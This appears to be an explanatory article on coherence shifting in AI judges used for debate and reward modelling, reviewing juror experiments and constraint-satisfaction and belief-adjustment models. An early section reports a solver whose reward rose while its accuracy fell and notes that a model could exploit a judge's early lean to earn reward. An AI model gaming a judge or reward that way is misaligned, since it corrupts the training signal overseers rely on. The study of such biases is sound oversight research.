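# Coherence shifting in AI judges: does an early lean change how later evidence is weighed?

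## What coherence shifting is and how to detect it in a judge

Coherence shifting is a bias in weighing evidence. Someone choosing between two conclusions, with evidence for each, starts to favour one and then rates the evidence to fit. Evidence for the favoured conclusion comes to look stronger and evidence for the other weaker, though the evidence itself hasn't changed. Psychologists have documented the effect in people who decide legal cases, diagnose patients and choose between flats. Whether language models show it too now matters because AI developers use them as judges. A model reads arguments or answers and returns a verdict or a score, which developers often use to shape another model.

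### What a judge does

A judge can be a person or a model. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers and the judge decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) gave each debater three turns of up to 100 words. Both debaters wrote at the same time, seeing only the earlier rounds. In a sequential debate, the second speaker has already read the first speaker's argument, and earlier work had found that this can bias the judge towards the second speaker. The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge may question it before deciding.

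A critique is a written assessment of an answer's faults and merits, which the judge may write itself or receive from another model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method based on critiques. A model solved a mathematics problem, the same model in a second role criticised the solution, and a weaker model voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The solver's reward was the share of votes that the answer was right, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

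Verdicts often train a language model indirectly, through a reward model. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare candidate answers, and developers fit a reward model to those preferences, then train the language model to maximise the reward model's scores.

In each arrangement, an error in the verdict becomes an error in what the trained model learns. Systematic errors do more harm than random ones because a model can learn to exploit them in training. For example, when Kenton and colleagues trained a solver without a critic, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Suppose a judge's early lean (the verdict it favours before it has seen all the evidence) affects how it weighs all later evidence. A model could then earn reward with an opening that sets the lean, and a critic would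 earn too little reward for a sound objection.

There is some reason to take coherence shifting seriously. In 14 of the 20 settings that *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviewed, at least 70% of the judges' errors were endorsements of a wrong answer. A judge that reads the proposed answer first and then underrates the objections would tend to make this kind of error, but so would a judge that cannot follow the objections.

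### The shift, and a worked example

In *The Coherence Effect*, Simon, Stenstrom and Read describe how evidence and conclusions influence each other. Evidence shapes the conclusion, as it should, but the emerging conclusion also affects how the evidence is rated. A coherence shift is a change in those ratings towards agreement with the emerging verdict.

Information distortion is a closely related term that is measured differently, as the gap between how someone who already has a favourite rates a new item and how someone without a favourite rates it. It therefore concerns the item that has just arrived, while a coherence shift can also affect items read before any lean existed. DeKay (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion*, treats them as two views of one phenomenon and finds that studies of people agree remarkably well across the two methods.

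To call a rating distorted one needs a standard, and log odds supply it. The likelihood ratio of an item is how much more probable that item is if answer A is true than if answer B is true. A judge starts with some odds on A (the probability of A divided by the probability of B) and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each independent item. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition:

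log odds after the item = log odds before it + log(likelihood ratio)

The last term is the item's weight, and it does not depend on the judge's present opinion. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) makes this point about models that receive outside evidence. The starting odds already include a reasoner's earlier support for an answer, so including that support in the evidence term too counts it twice. Because the weights are added, the order of independent items should not matter.

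Suppose a judge starts at 50% on A and sees four independent items with likelihood ratios 3, 1/2, 1/3 and 2. Their weights in natural logarithms are +1.10, −0.69, −1.10 and +0.69, which sum to zero, so an even-handed judge ends at 50%. A second judge halves the log weight of any item against its current lean and increases by half the log weight of any item that favours it. It also starts at 50%, so it has no lean yet and counts the first item in full. The table gives the probability of A after each item.

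| Order of likelihood ratios | Judge | 1st item | 2nd item | 3rd item | 4th item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1/2, 1/3, 2 | even-handed | 75% | 60% | 33% | 50% |
| 3, 1/2, 1/3, 2 | shifting | 75% | 68% | 55% | 78% |
| 1/3, 2, 3, 1/2 | even-handed | 25% | 40% | 67% | 50% |
| 1/3, 2, 3, 1/2 | shifting | 25% | 32% | 45% | 22% |

The even-handed judge switches sides partway through, as the evidence warrants, while the shifting judge stays on the side it started on. Two items in a row against A lower the shifting judge's confidence in A only to 55%, and one modest item in favour then raises it to 78%. With the same four items in the other order, it ends at 22%. The halving rule is an arbitrary choice that keeps the arithmetic easy. The example also depends on the items being independent. When items bear on one another, a judge can have good reason to rate one of them differently in light of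 the rest.

### Measuring it

The measurement takes four steps. Rate each item alone, without sight of the other evidence (an isolated rating). Rate it again when it comes up in the sequence. Count the difference as positive if it runs towards the judge's current lean and negative if it runs away. Then average over the items. With ratings above zero favouring A,

signed change = (rating in sequence − isolated rating) × lean

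where the lean is +1 if the judge favoured A just before the item and −1 if it favoured B. Items that arrive when the judge has no lean drop out. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians’ diagnostic judgments*, used a measure of this kind for doctors, with the most recent estimate of each diagnosis as the lean.

In the first order of the example, the judge leans to A. The weight of the second item goes from −0.69 to −0.35, the third from −1.10 to −0.55 and the fourth from +0.69 to +1.04. All three changes are towards A, and the average signed change is +0.41. In the other order, the judge leans to B, all three changes are towards B, and the average is again +0.41. If changes towards A were always counted as positive, whichever way the judge leaned, the two orders would cancel out and the judge would look unbiased.

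The average signed change can still suggest a coherence shift where there is none. Suppose a judge counts the first item in full and every later item at half weight, whichever way it points. In the first order, its average signed change, read from its log odds, is +0.18, because two of the three later items oppose the lean and giving them less weight looks like a bias toward it. The item that supports the lean would lose weight in this judge but gain weight under a coherence shift, so a study should report supporting and opposing items separately.

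### Why a changed verdict does not settle the matter

Most tests of model judges measure only verdicts, usually with the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change when the order of the same material is reversed. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models decide legal disputes and found that reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed between 11% and 58% of outcomes, depending on the model.

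Several different faults produce flips. Position bias is a preference for an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. A judge that always picks the first party will flip every time without weighing any evidence. The legal study found significant position bias in eight of its models, but also far more flips than a steady preference for one position could explain. Primacy and recency mean that the evidence seen first or last, respectively, has the greater influence on the verdict, whatever the cause. In the example, the judge with flagging attention ends at 63% for A in one order and 37% in the other, so primacy alone flips its verdict. When *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) put the supporting half of a balanced set of evidence first, models stayed closer to their prior belief. Both a coherence shift and flagging attention would produce this result.

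A judge can also show coherence shifting without changing its verdict when the order changes. If we reverse the first order exactly, to 2, 1/3, 1/2, 3, the shifting judge ends at 59% for A, compared with 78% before. The verdict is A both times, so the flip rate is zero even though the judge distorted every item after the first.

Anchoring is a pull towards a value seen early, even an irrelevant one. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tests for it by showing a model a number 1.5 times too high or too low, presented either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as a reliable reference. On a log scale, the score is the gap between the two estimates divided by the gap between the two anchors. A random number supports neither side of any question, so it can shift an estimate without changing how the model rates any piece of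 evidence.

Sycophancy, which *CogBias* (2026) describes as agreement with a user's stated belief regardless of accuracy, starts from someone else's opinion. A sycophantic judge might rate every speech fairly and then overrule its own ratings. Other kinds of authority can have a similar effect. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to the computer system confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows, and scored the run 0.99. A judge that had first received a false warning, supposedly from an expert, confirmed the same 200 rows but failed the run with a score of 0.70. This looks like deference, because the verdict changed even though both judges found the same facts. A user's remark or an expert's warning could also create an early lean that then distorts how the judge weighs later items, so a clean test leaves such remarks out.

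Belief entrenchment is the tendency for beliefs to move further in the direction they already lean. A well-calibrated reasoner cannot expect its own beliefs to do this, because if it expected to be at 80% after the next speech, it should be at 80% now. A coherence shift would cause entrenchment, but so would being too cautious at the start, and we cannot tell the two apart from a record of beliefs alone.

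A bias towards the early leader can occur alongside recency, though this is the least intuitive case because such a bias sounds as though it must produce primacy. DeKay notes that studies of physicians found distorted ratings together with either recency in the diagnosis or no order effect. He suggests that the later, conflicting items carried more weight because the physicians had to answer several questions about each. For example, suppose a judge keeps only a quarter of its earlier log odds when a new item arrives, and halves the log weight of any item against its lean. Starting from even odds, if it sees a likelihood ratio of 3 and then one of 1/3, it ends at 43% for A; in the opposite order it ends at 57%. Both times the verdict follows the last item, even though the judge underrated it. The judge's new lean would then bias its rating of any third item. Forgetting on this scale is plausible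 for a model. On arithmetic problems, Kawada and Kellis found that models gave their own prior preference between answers only 0.20 to 0.65 of its proper weight once someone else proposed an answer.

### The full test for a model judge

To identify a coherence shift, a test must collect isolated ratings from the judge, ratings after each speech, and ratings with the same speeches in reverse order.

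The first step is to collect isolated ratings. In a fresh context, the judge sees the question, the two answers and one speech, and rates how strongly the speech supports A over B. Isolating the ratings takes more work in studies of people. Holyoak and Simon (1999), in *Bidirectional Reasoning in Decision Making by Constraint Satisfaction*, had students rate the arguments from a lawsuit before they had heard of it, with each argument attached to a different company or person. Nurek and colleagues scrambled the symptoms of three patients, assigned each symptom to a new patient of slightly different age, and never asked for a diagnosis. In a second study, they used each doctor's own ratings as the baseline, collected a month apart. The month is unnecessary with a model, which carries nothing over from one fresh context to the next. A model can also rate the same speech dozens of times, which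 helps with a problem Nurek and colleagues raise, that any error in the baseline rating carries into the distortion score.

If training has left the judge leaning towards A, its isolated ratings may lean that way too, even in a fresh context. The test should therefore record the probability the judge gives A before any speech, and mostly use questions where that probability is near 50%.

Next, after each speech in the sequence, the judge rates that speech on the same scale and then gives its probability for A. Both measures are necessary because, as DeKay points out, people change both their evaluation of an item and the weight they give it. A judge might call a speech strong and then hardly change its probability. After the last speech but before the verdict, the judge rates every speech again, to show whether it has revised its earlier ratings. Ratings collected after a verdict could be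 mere justification. Holyoak and Simon included an interim round for this reason and found that most of the shift had already occurred by then.

The questions used in the test can affect its results. Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016), in *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, compared doctors who used one scale running from diagnosis A to diagnosis B with doctors who rated each diagnosis on a separate scale, and the two groups differed in how they downplayed the diagnosis they favored less. A model judge poses another problem because it can still see its earlier answers. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) attributes a model's tendency to keep its first answer to a drive for self-consistency, using a condition that hid the answer from the model. A second version of the test should also hide the judge's earlier answers, by starting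 each stage afresh with only the speeches so far.

The next run presents the speeches in reverse order. If the speeches alternate between the sides, the other side now opens, and the judge leans the opposite way when it rates the same speech. If the judge's coherence is shifting, the speech's rating should change with the lean. The rating should instead change with the speech's place in the sequence, whichever side is ahead, if the fault depends only on place. A further run with the labels of the two answers swapped controls for position bias.

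Rebuttals in debates are harder to test this way. A judge that reads a rebuttal alone, or before the claim it answers, could rate it differently just because it is harder to understand. Opening speeches that both sides write at the same time, as in Carro and colleagues' debates, are safer to use.

No published study seems to have had a model judge rate debate speeches both alone and in sequence. In the closest work, *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models biology results bearing on a hypothesis and measured the weight of each result as the change in the model's log odds. The unit is the deciban, ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio, so doubling the odds is about 3 decibans. In one test, a model saw a supporting result alone, a constructed equal and opposite result alone, and then both together.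 The weight of the pair differed from the sum of the single weights by 0.26 decibans for GPT-5.6-sol, 1.55 for Claude Opus 5 and 7.54 for the open model Qwen3 answering without a reasoning step. Qwen3's gap is a factor of almost six in the odds, so it clearly weighs a result differently when another accompanies it. But the measure gives only the size of the gap, not its direction, and the team averaged over both orders of the pair, which removes any effect of which result came first.

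A second probe varied the position of one strong supporting result in a list of otherwise neutral ones. When the strong result came first, Claude Opus 5's final confidence in the hypothesis was slightly lower, by 0.27 decibans, while that of a classifier the team had trained was higher, by 1.01 decibans. The classifier's increase fits both ordinary primacy and a coherence shift, since a judge that already leans towards the hypothesis could treat the nine neutral results that follow as support. Measuring the weight given to each neutral result, first alone and then in its position in the list, would distinguish the two explanations.

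## Experiments on human jurors and decision makers

Psychologists have already run most of the full test on people, with materials that range from a libel suit to a choice between backpacks.

### The Quest case

Holyoak and Simon wrote a fictional lawsuit with no obvious right answer. Quest, a software company, was in financial trouble when Jack Smith, a dissatisfied shareholder, posted a negative message about its prospects on an electronic bulletin board for investors. The share price plummeted and Quest went bankrupt. Smith did not know that the company had been developing a product that might have saved it. Quest sued him for libel.

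Each side made one argument on each of six disputed points. Three points were about facts: whether Smith's message was well founded, whether the message or bad management caused the collapse, and whether Smith acted out of spite or to protect other investors. The other three were about law and policy: whether Smith had broken a company rule by not notifying management first, whether society should regulate speech on the internet, and whether the internet is more like a newspaper, which libel law covers, or a telephone system, which it doesn't.

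Before they saw the case, students at the University of California, Los Angeles answered questions about parallel situations on a scale from −5 to 5. After giving a verdict, they rated the arguments in the case. Holyoak and Simon converted every rating so that positive numbers favoured Quest, then averaged over the six points.

The main analysis covered 48 students, of whom 26 found for Quest and 22 for Smith. Before the case, the future Quest supporters averaged 0.37 and the future Smith supporters −0.20, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. After the verdict, the averages were 1.42 and −1.56. The gap between the groups had grown from 0.57 to 2.98, and the students' views on all six points had moved towards their verdicts. Three-quarters of the students rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and only 5% rated it at 1 or 2.

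The students split almost evenly on the verdict, but few found the case a close call. Their ratings of the arguments show how both could be true. Before the case, the students who would side with Quest and those who would side with Smith mildly agreed both that the internet resembles a newspaper and that it resembles a telephone system. Students who liked one comparison tended slightly to like the other (a correlation of 0.28). Afterwards the correlation was −0.65. Quest's supporters now accepted the newspaper comparison and rejected the telephone one, and Smith's supporters did the reverse, though both groups had read the same arguments.

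Sorting people by their verdict, however, can produce a gap between the groups even when the verdict doesn't influence their scores. Suppose reading the case changes each student's view of each point at random, and each student then finds for the side with the higher total. The students who find for Quest will have higher scores than the others, because those scores determined their verdicts. With six independent points and a standard deviation of 2.5 on each, the gap in average scores would be about 1.6, more than half of what Holyoak and Simon observed.

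The average correlation between two points rose from 0.06 before the case to 0.42 after it, which rules out this explanation. If students had changed their minds about each point independently, the six points would have remained uncorrelated across students, however large the gap between the verdict groups. Instead, students who thought Smith's message was unfounded also tended to want more regulation of online speech, although the first opinion is no reason for the second.

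In a smaller repeat, 19 students gave the isolated ratings a week before they saw the case. The two groups started almost level, at −0.34 for students who later sided with Quest and −0.30 for those who later sided with Smith, and ended at 0.94 and −1.03. So the groups can diverge even when they don't disagree at the start.

### Changing one fact about the defendant

The ratings could still be correlated because of something other than the verdict, such as differences in how much students trusted Smith. So in their third experiment, Holyoak and Simon manipulated the case itself. Half of the 64 students read that Smith had a history of constructively criticising companies he invested in, and the other half read that he had a history of harming and libelling them. This information bears directly only on his motive.

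The description of Smith changed the verdicts a great deal. Of those who read about the good Smith, 28% found for Quest, compared with 78% of those who read about the bad one. The description also affected the other five points. The two groups had nearly the same average on these before the case, 0.01 for the good Smith and −0.27 for the bad, but afterwards the averages were −0.71 and 0.93.

This is better evidence than the first experiment, because the experimenters rather than the students decided which way each group would lean. But a known libeller is also less credible, so students could reasonably doubt his claim that the message was true, or that he followed the company's rule, even if they weren't leaning towards a verdict. Holyoak and Simon compared statistical models of the two explanations. The models in which Smith's character affected the other points only through his motive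 and the verdict fitted better than those in which it affected them directly.

The two points that Smith's character should not affect are whether society should regulate online speech and whether the internet resembles a newspaper. On those two, the groups did not differ significantly after the verdict (p = 0.28 and p = 0.12). They did differ significantly on the truth of the message, the cause of the collapse and the company rule, where credibility is a possible explanation. The claim that a shift spreads to logically unrelated points therefore rests more on the correlations than on the manipulation.

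The students then decided a second case, about bonuses at an internet company called Infoscience. One of its two disputes was whether the company was more like the local newspaper or the local telephone company. Ratings of the analogy carried over from the Quest case (a correlation of 0.45), though the effect on verdicts was too small to be significant. A judge who decides several cases in a row may therefore carry a shifted rating from one case into the next.

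People seem not to notice that their ratings have changed. At the end of the session, Holyoak and Simon asked the students to recall their original ratings. Quest's supporters had originally averaged −0.10 but remembered an average of 0.16, while Smith's supporters had averaged −0.34 but remembered −0.81. Both groups misremembered in the direction of their verdict. Comparing two ratings of an argument is therefore a much better way to detect a change than asking people whether they have changed their minds about it.

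### Shifts before the verdict

An older explanation for ratings that fit a verdict is Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people revise their attitudes after committing to a choice, to avoid the discomfort of thinking it was wrong. On this view, people weigh the evidence fairly and distort it only afterward, to justify their decision. In *The Emergence of Coherence Over the Course of Decision Making*, Simon, Pham and colleagues (2001) tested whether the shift begins before people commit.

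All three of their experiments used the Quest case and three rounds of ratings: before the case, after reading it but before any verdict, and after the verdict. In the first experiment, the students knew they would act as the judge but were told to wait for another judge's ruling in a similar case. Half stated a preliminary leaning and then rated the arguments. The other half rated the arguments first, before stating a leaning could commit them to a side. The order made no difference.

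The second experiment removed the decision. The students believed they were in a memory study and tried to memorise the arguments. In the third, some students expected to hear more about the case later, some to explain the arguments to another student, and some to judge. The table shows how far apart the eventual Quest and Smith supporters were in each round.

| Instructions before the verdict | Students analysed | Gap before the case | Gap before the verdict | Gap after the verdict |
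|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the decision | 47 | 0.80 | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| Memorise the arguments | 120 | 0.77 | 2.18 | 2.67 |
| Judge, hear more, or explain to someone | 157 | 0.32 | 2.03 | 2.50 |

Between 74% and 82% of the total growth in the gap came before the verdict. Most of the agreement among the ratings also developed before the verdict. Cronbach's alpha, which is near 0 when ratings are unrelated and near 1 when they all move together, was around 0 before the case and between 0.70 and 0.77 before the verdict. It rose only to 0.80 afterwards.

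The memory experiment is the most striking of the three because nobody had asked those students to take a side. Some may have privately picked one, which would itself be an early lean. A lean evidently can form and affect the ratings even when people are told to suspend judgment or are told nothing about judging. Later justification can account for at most the remaining quarter or so of the shift.

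Two checks suggest that the repeated ratings do not themselves create the consistency. Simon and colleagues had another 25 students rate the isolated arguments twice without ever seeing the case, and found no shift. In Holyoak and Simon's first experiment, half of the students analysed rated the arguments twice and half three times, and the shifts were about equally large. A wish to be consistent with one's own earlier answers should, if anything, keep a rating near its first value and so make the shift look smaller.

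These checks leave open one possibility, that being asked to rate twelve arguments pushes people to settle on a side sooner than silent reading would. The control group can't exclude this because it had no case to take sides on, and it's hard to see how any study could collect ratings without asking for them.

### Other cases, and people who change sides

The Quest case is designed to split students evenly, which limits how far its results generalise. When the evidence is balanced, a small early preference can grow. Simon and colleagues do not claim that their conclusions hold where the evidence clearly favours one side.

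Verdicts were less evenly split in some later cases. In *Constraint Satisfaction Processes in Social Reasoning*, Read, Snow and Simon (2003) recruited 334 adults online to judge an employee accused of murdering a security guard, and 36% convicted him. Participants who convicted and those who acquitted both shifted their ratings of the facts towards their verdict. They also shifted their general beliefs, such as whether people are usually accurate when they identify someone they have seen once or twice before. This change in their view of witnesses in general also changed the standard by which they would assess the next one.

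In a companion study, 183 people read about a dating couple, Jenny and Mark, and decided whether to spend $50 on an engagement present. Readers who bought the present came to see the couple's history as more promising, and readers who declined came to see it as less promising. General beliefs about relationships did not shift in this study. Some participants were told that the task measured their social intelligence, which should have made them think harder, but their views of the couple's history shifted just as much.

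In *The Redux of Cognitive Consistency Theories*, Simon, Snow and Read (2004) varied the strength of the evidence in a legal case in one study and the standard of proof in another. Both changes made a large difference to how the verdicts divided, but the pattern of coherence shifts stayed the same. A study that recorded only verdicts would have missed this similarity. The shifts were also similar among people with different attitudes. These findings do not extend to an overwhelming case, where one side's arguments may be too weak for anyone to lean towards them.

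In the same work, some people changed their preferred verdict partway through, and their ratings of the facts changed to fit the new preference. This is evidence that the ratings don't merely express a fixed outlook, such as distrust of corporations, which would not reverse within the hour. It's less clear whether the verdict or the ratings changed first. Someone might re-read the evidence, find it weaker than they had thought, and so change sides. To find out, an experimenter has to set the lean, as the two versions of Smith's character partly did.

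People who change sides don't always re-rate the evidence. In Holyoak and Simon's first experiment, six students switched sides between their preliminary leaning and their verdict. The three who moved to Quest rated the arguments in Quest's favour, as expected, but the three who moved to Smith also continued to rate them in Quest's favour, and just as strongly, with an average of 2.06 in both groups. Six people are too few to support a general conclusion.

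A larger group comes from Carbone's (2015) dissertation at Florida International University, *It Must Have Been Him*, in which 306 student mock jurors decided a murder case and rated items of evidence from −7 (strongly implies not guilty) to 7 (strongly implies guilty). Forty-six changed their verdict. Those who moved to guilty raised their average rating of six items they had already seen from −0.45 to 0.33, while those who moved to acquittal barely changed theirs, from −0.04 to 0.08. New evidence had arrived between the two ratings, which may have given the jurors a good reason to change their verdict, but not obviously a reason to rate the old items differently. Overall, ratings seem to follow a changed preference, though less reliably than they follow a steady one.

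Researchers have also found the effect outside the courtroom. In *The Coherence Effect*, Simon and colleagues list probabilistic judgments (Glöckner, Betsch and Schindler, 2010), choices between job offers, and financial auditing. The usual explanation is that the conclusion and the evidence form a network in which they adjust to one another. *Structural Dynamics of Cognition* (Simon and Holyoak, 2002) traces this explanation back to mid-century social psychology.

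### Rating one item at a time

All the studies of the Quest case collected ratings after people had read the whole case, so they show that a shift has happened by a certain stage, but not how an early lean affects the way people weigh the next item. Russo and colleagues developed a stepwise method for measuring this in the 1990s, using consumer products. As Simon and colleagues describe it, participants choosing between two products learned about them one feature at a time and rated how strongly each feature favoured one or the other. A control group rated the same features without connection to any particular product, and its average served as the neutral rating for measuring information distortion.

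For example, suppose the control group rates a zip at 0, on a scale where positive numbers favour backpack A. People who already prefer A rate it at 0.8, and people who prefer B rate it at −0.6. Both groups have distorted their ratings towards their favourite, and with equal numbers in each group, the average distortion is 0.7.

No one in this design rates the same item twice, so the worry about repeated rating doesn't apply. But the neutral rating comes from other people, and an individual's departure from it may be honest disagreement, so only the average over many people is informative. Russo and colleagues found that participants consistently overrated the features of the product they preferred and underrated those of its rival. They found distortion even when they described two products without asking for a choice. Ratings kept changing after a choice, but less than before it.

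Carlson and Russo extended the stepwise method to mock jurors in 2001. Carbone's murder case is similar in that jurors received two items after stating a leaning. The same jurors also rated items in isolation.

The case contained six partisan items, including fingerprints, an eyewitness and traffic camera footage, each with an incriminating and an exonerating version. One juror might read about a witness who saw the defendant commit the crime, and another about a witness who saw someone else. Every juror received three incriminating and three exonerating items, and Carbone randomised which side came first. Holyoak and Simon had also varied the order of the sides, so the main improvement was making the items reversible. If each item always favours the same side, a juror who finds fingerprints convincing will side with whichever party has them, and this can look like a preference for that party.

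The shift still appeared. Among jurors who did not switch, the average rating of those who convicted rose from 0.47 before the case to 1.50 when they stated a leaning and 1.85 after the verdict. The average for those who acquitted fell from −0.76 to −1.51 and then stayed there. Like the students in the Quest case, the jurors misremembered their original ratings. Those who convicted recalled an average of 1.66, more than three times the true figure. Coherent ratings do not always come with great certainty, however, as average confidence was only moderate, at 3.32 on a scale from −7 to 7.

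After stating a leaning, the jurors read two ambiguous items, the defendant's phone records and a questionable alibi, which both sides had agreed to present. On average, jurors who leaned towards guilt rated these items as incriminating (2.20), while those who leaned towards innocence rated them as exonerating (−0.84). Carbone takes this as evidence that the leaning biased how jurors read the new material.

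The isolated ratings suggest that the lean caused only part of the later three-point gap between the two groups. Before the case began, the groups had already rated matching items at 1.00 and −0.55, which accounts for about half of the gap. The lean can explain only the change from these starting points, which was 1.20 points towards guilt in one group and 0.29 points towards innocence in the other. The second change was not statistically significant. Averaged over all the jurors, ratings moved about 0.6 points towards the current lean on a 15-point scale.

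Carbone suggests that jurors find it easier to see guilt than innocence, which would explain why one group moved so much more than the other. A simpler possibility is that an alibi may look worse in a detailed murder case than in a short vignette. If the case made both items look about 0.45 points worse to everybody, then a leaning that shifted ratings by 0.75 points in either direction would produce these figures.

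Jurors' general attitudes to prosecution and defence may partly explain their initial lean, but they predicted the direction of the shift only weakly, with a correlation of 0.18. Carbone measured those attitudes at the end, by which time they may have shifted too, as general beliefs did in Read and colleagues' murder case.

The order of the two sides also affected verdicts. Among jurors with no special instructions, 52% convicted when the prosecution spoke last and 27% when the defence did, which is a recency effect. Ratings from the same study show that jurors had shifted their view of the evidence well before the end, although the verdicts alone would suggest that they had kept an open mind until then. Recency and distorted ratings also occurred together in some of the physician studies that DeKay discusses.

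It is unclear whether professionals are less prone to coherence shifting. Carbone gave the murder case to nine public defenders, lawyers who represent defendants who can't afford their own. Eight said that the defendant was not guilty, and Carbone reversed the scores of the ninth, who would have convicted. Their average ratings of the partisan items did not change significantly, measuring −1.83 before the case, −1.63 midway and −2.10 at the end. Years of questioning prosecution evidence may protect them from shifting. But nine people are too few to rule out an effect this size. They also rated isolated evidence much further towards innocence than the students who acquitted, so they may already have leaned that way before the case.

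A last experiment, with 276 students, tested whether hearing the other side promptly would weaken the coherence shift. Everyone read the prosecution's account first. Some read the defence's account immediately afterwards, while others read it only after reading and rating the evidence. The timing had no effect on verdicts, with 38% and 36% convicting. Among those who acquitted, the students who read the defence's account immediately gave final ratings of −1.66, against −1.19 for the rest, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09). Carbone reads this as evidence that a prompt defence weakens the coherence shift. Yet those students ended up further from neutral, which would more naturally suggest a stronger shift towards innocence. They may also have avoided a shift towards guilt. The experiment collected no isolated ratings, so its results can't show which explanation is right.

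## Formal models of why evidence is reweighted, and when that is rational

Psychologists have turned the network explanation of coherence shifts into a calculation small enough to do by hand, in which an early lean changes the ratings of the evidence. An older model of belief updating predicts almost the opposite. Some changes of rating are consistent with probability theory and others are not.

### Constraint satisfaction networks

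In a parallel constraint satisfaction network, every item of evidence and every possible verdict is a node. A node's activation, here between −1 and 1, represents how strongly the judge accepts the item or favours the verdict. Positive links join nodes that fit together, such as an item and the verdict it supports, and negative links join nodes that conflict, such as two rival verdicts. In *Toward a General Framework of Biased Reasoning*, Simon and Read (2023) treat two elements as fitting together if they support the same conclusion, even when nothing else connects them. That would explain why the students' views on internet regulation and on the truth of Smith's message became correlated in the Quest case.

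Influence runs both ways along a link. At each step, a node's input is the sum of its neighbours' activations, each multiplied by the weight of the link. A common update rule comes from a model of reading that James McClelland and David Rumelhart published in 1981:

new activation = (1 − decay) × old activation + input × (1 − old activation), if the input is positive

new activation = (1 − decay) × old activation + input × (1 + old activation), if the input is negative

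The decay pulls every node's activation back towards zero, and the last factor keeps activations within their limits. All the nodes update together repeatedly until their activations stop changing, which is called settling.

Suppose items 1 and 2 support verdict A and item 3 supports verdict B. Each item receives a constant input of 0.2 for its own merits. The links between items and verdicts have a weight of 0.2, the link between the verdicts has a weight of −0.4, and the decay is 0.1. An item with no verdict attached would settle at 0.67, so we can treat that as each item's isolated rating and start the items there, with both verdicts at zero.

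In the first step, A receives 0.2 × 0.67 from each of its two items and rises to 0.27, while B rises to 0.13. In the second step, A's activation feeds back to items 1 and 2, raising the input to each to 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.25 and the rating of each to 0.9 × 0.67 + 0.25 × 0.33 = 0.68. A also inhibits B, reducing B's input to 0.13 − 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.03.

| Step | Items 1 and 2 (for A) | Item 3 (for B) | Verdict A | Verdict B |
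|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.63 | −0.07 |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.81 | −0.50 |
| Settled | 0.79 | 0.35 | 0.86 | −0.73 |

Item 3 loses almost half its rating, even though it has the same merits as the other two. If we cut the links that run from the verdicts back to the items, A still wins, by 0.84 to −0.67, but all three items stay at 0.67. We therefore can't tell from the verdict whether the feedback exists.

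An early lean matters most when the evidence is tied. With one item on each side, if verdict A starts at 0.1 instead of zero, the network settles on A, with A's item at 0.78 and B's at 0.36. If B starts at 0.1 instead, the figures swap. With a weaker link between the verdicts, the network could stay undecided, so this result depends on weights that would have to be estimated for any real judge.

The settled activations also barely reflect how close the case was. A ends at 0.82 when the evidence is tied and at 0.86 when two items support it and one counts against it. If jurors convict once their confidence passes a threshold, settling could push their confidence in a weak case past even a high threshold. Glöckner and Engel (2013), in *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, tested this possibility. They also tested whether people who build a coherent picture pay little attention to the stated strength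 of each item. Such people might know that eyewitnesses are unreliable and still treat a witness who is 80% sure like one who is 99% sure.

American model jury instructions for "preponderance of the evidence" (more likely than not) and "beyond a reasonable doubt" changed conviction rates in the intended direction, and coherence shifts did not undermine the difference. Even very large changes in stated probabilities, with the facts otherwise the same, did not change conviction rates. In the earlier version of the work, *Can We Trust Intuitive Jurors?*, Engel and Glöckner (2008) also asked for the minimum probability of guilt needed to convict, and the answers differed too little between the two standards.

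So jurors can follow a verbal standard that they can't translate into a number. In a network model, the instruction might act as extra support for acquittal while the network settles, rather than as a threshold jurors apply to the finished verdict. That interpretation fits the results, though the experiments don't test it directly.

### The belief-adjustment model

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn's belief-adjustment model, from 1992, has no feedback from verdict to evidence. A person holds a belief between 0 and 1 and adjusts it for each item:

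new belief = old belief + w × (s − R)

Here s is the person's evaluation of the item, R is the reference point for that evaluation, and w is the weight of the adjustment. When people treat items as arguments for or against a claim, R is 0 and s runs from −1 to 1. The weight depends on where the belief already stands:

w = α × old belief, for an item against the claim

w = β × (1 − old belief), for an item in its favour

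The constants α and β, between 0 and 1, measure sensitivity to each kind of evidence. An opposing item can lower a high belief further than a low one. In *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment*, Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the same disconfirming information has a greater impact when the anchor is larger.

With α = β = 1, a starting belief of 0.50, and two items rated +0.4 and −0.4, belief rises to 0.70 if the favourable item comes first, then falls by 0.4 × 0.70 to 0.42. If the unfavourable item comes first, belief falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58. In both orders, belief ends up on the last item's side of 0.50. The gap between the two results is 0.16, the product of the two strengths, so the model predicts more recency when conflicting items are further apart. Two items on the same side produce no order effect, because each favourable item shrinks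 the remaining distance to 1 by a fixed proportion, and the result is the same in either order.

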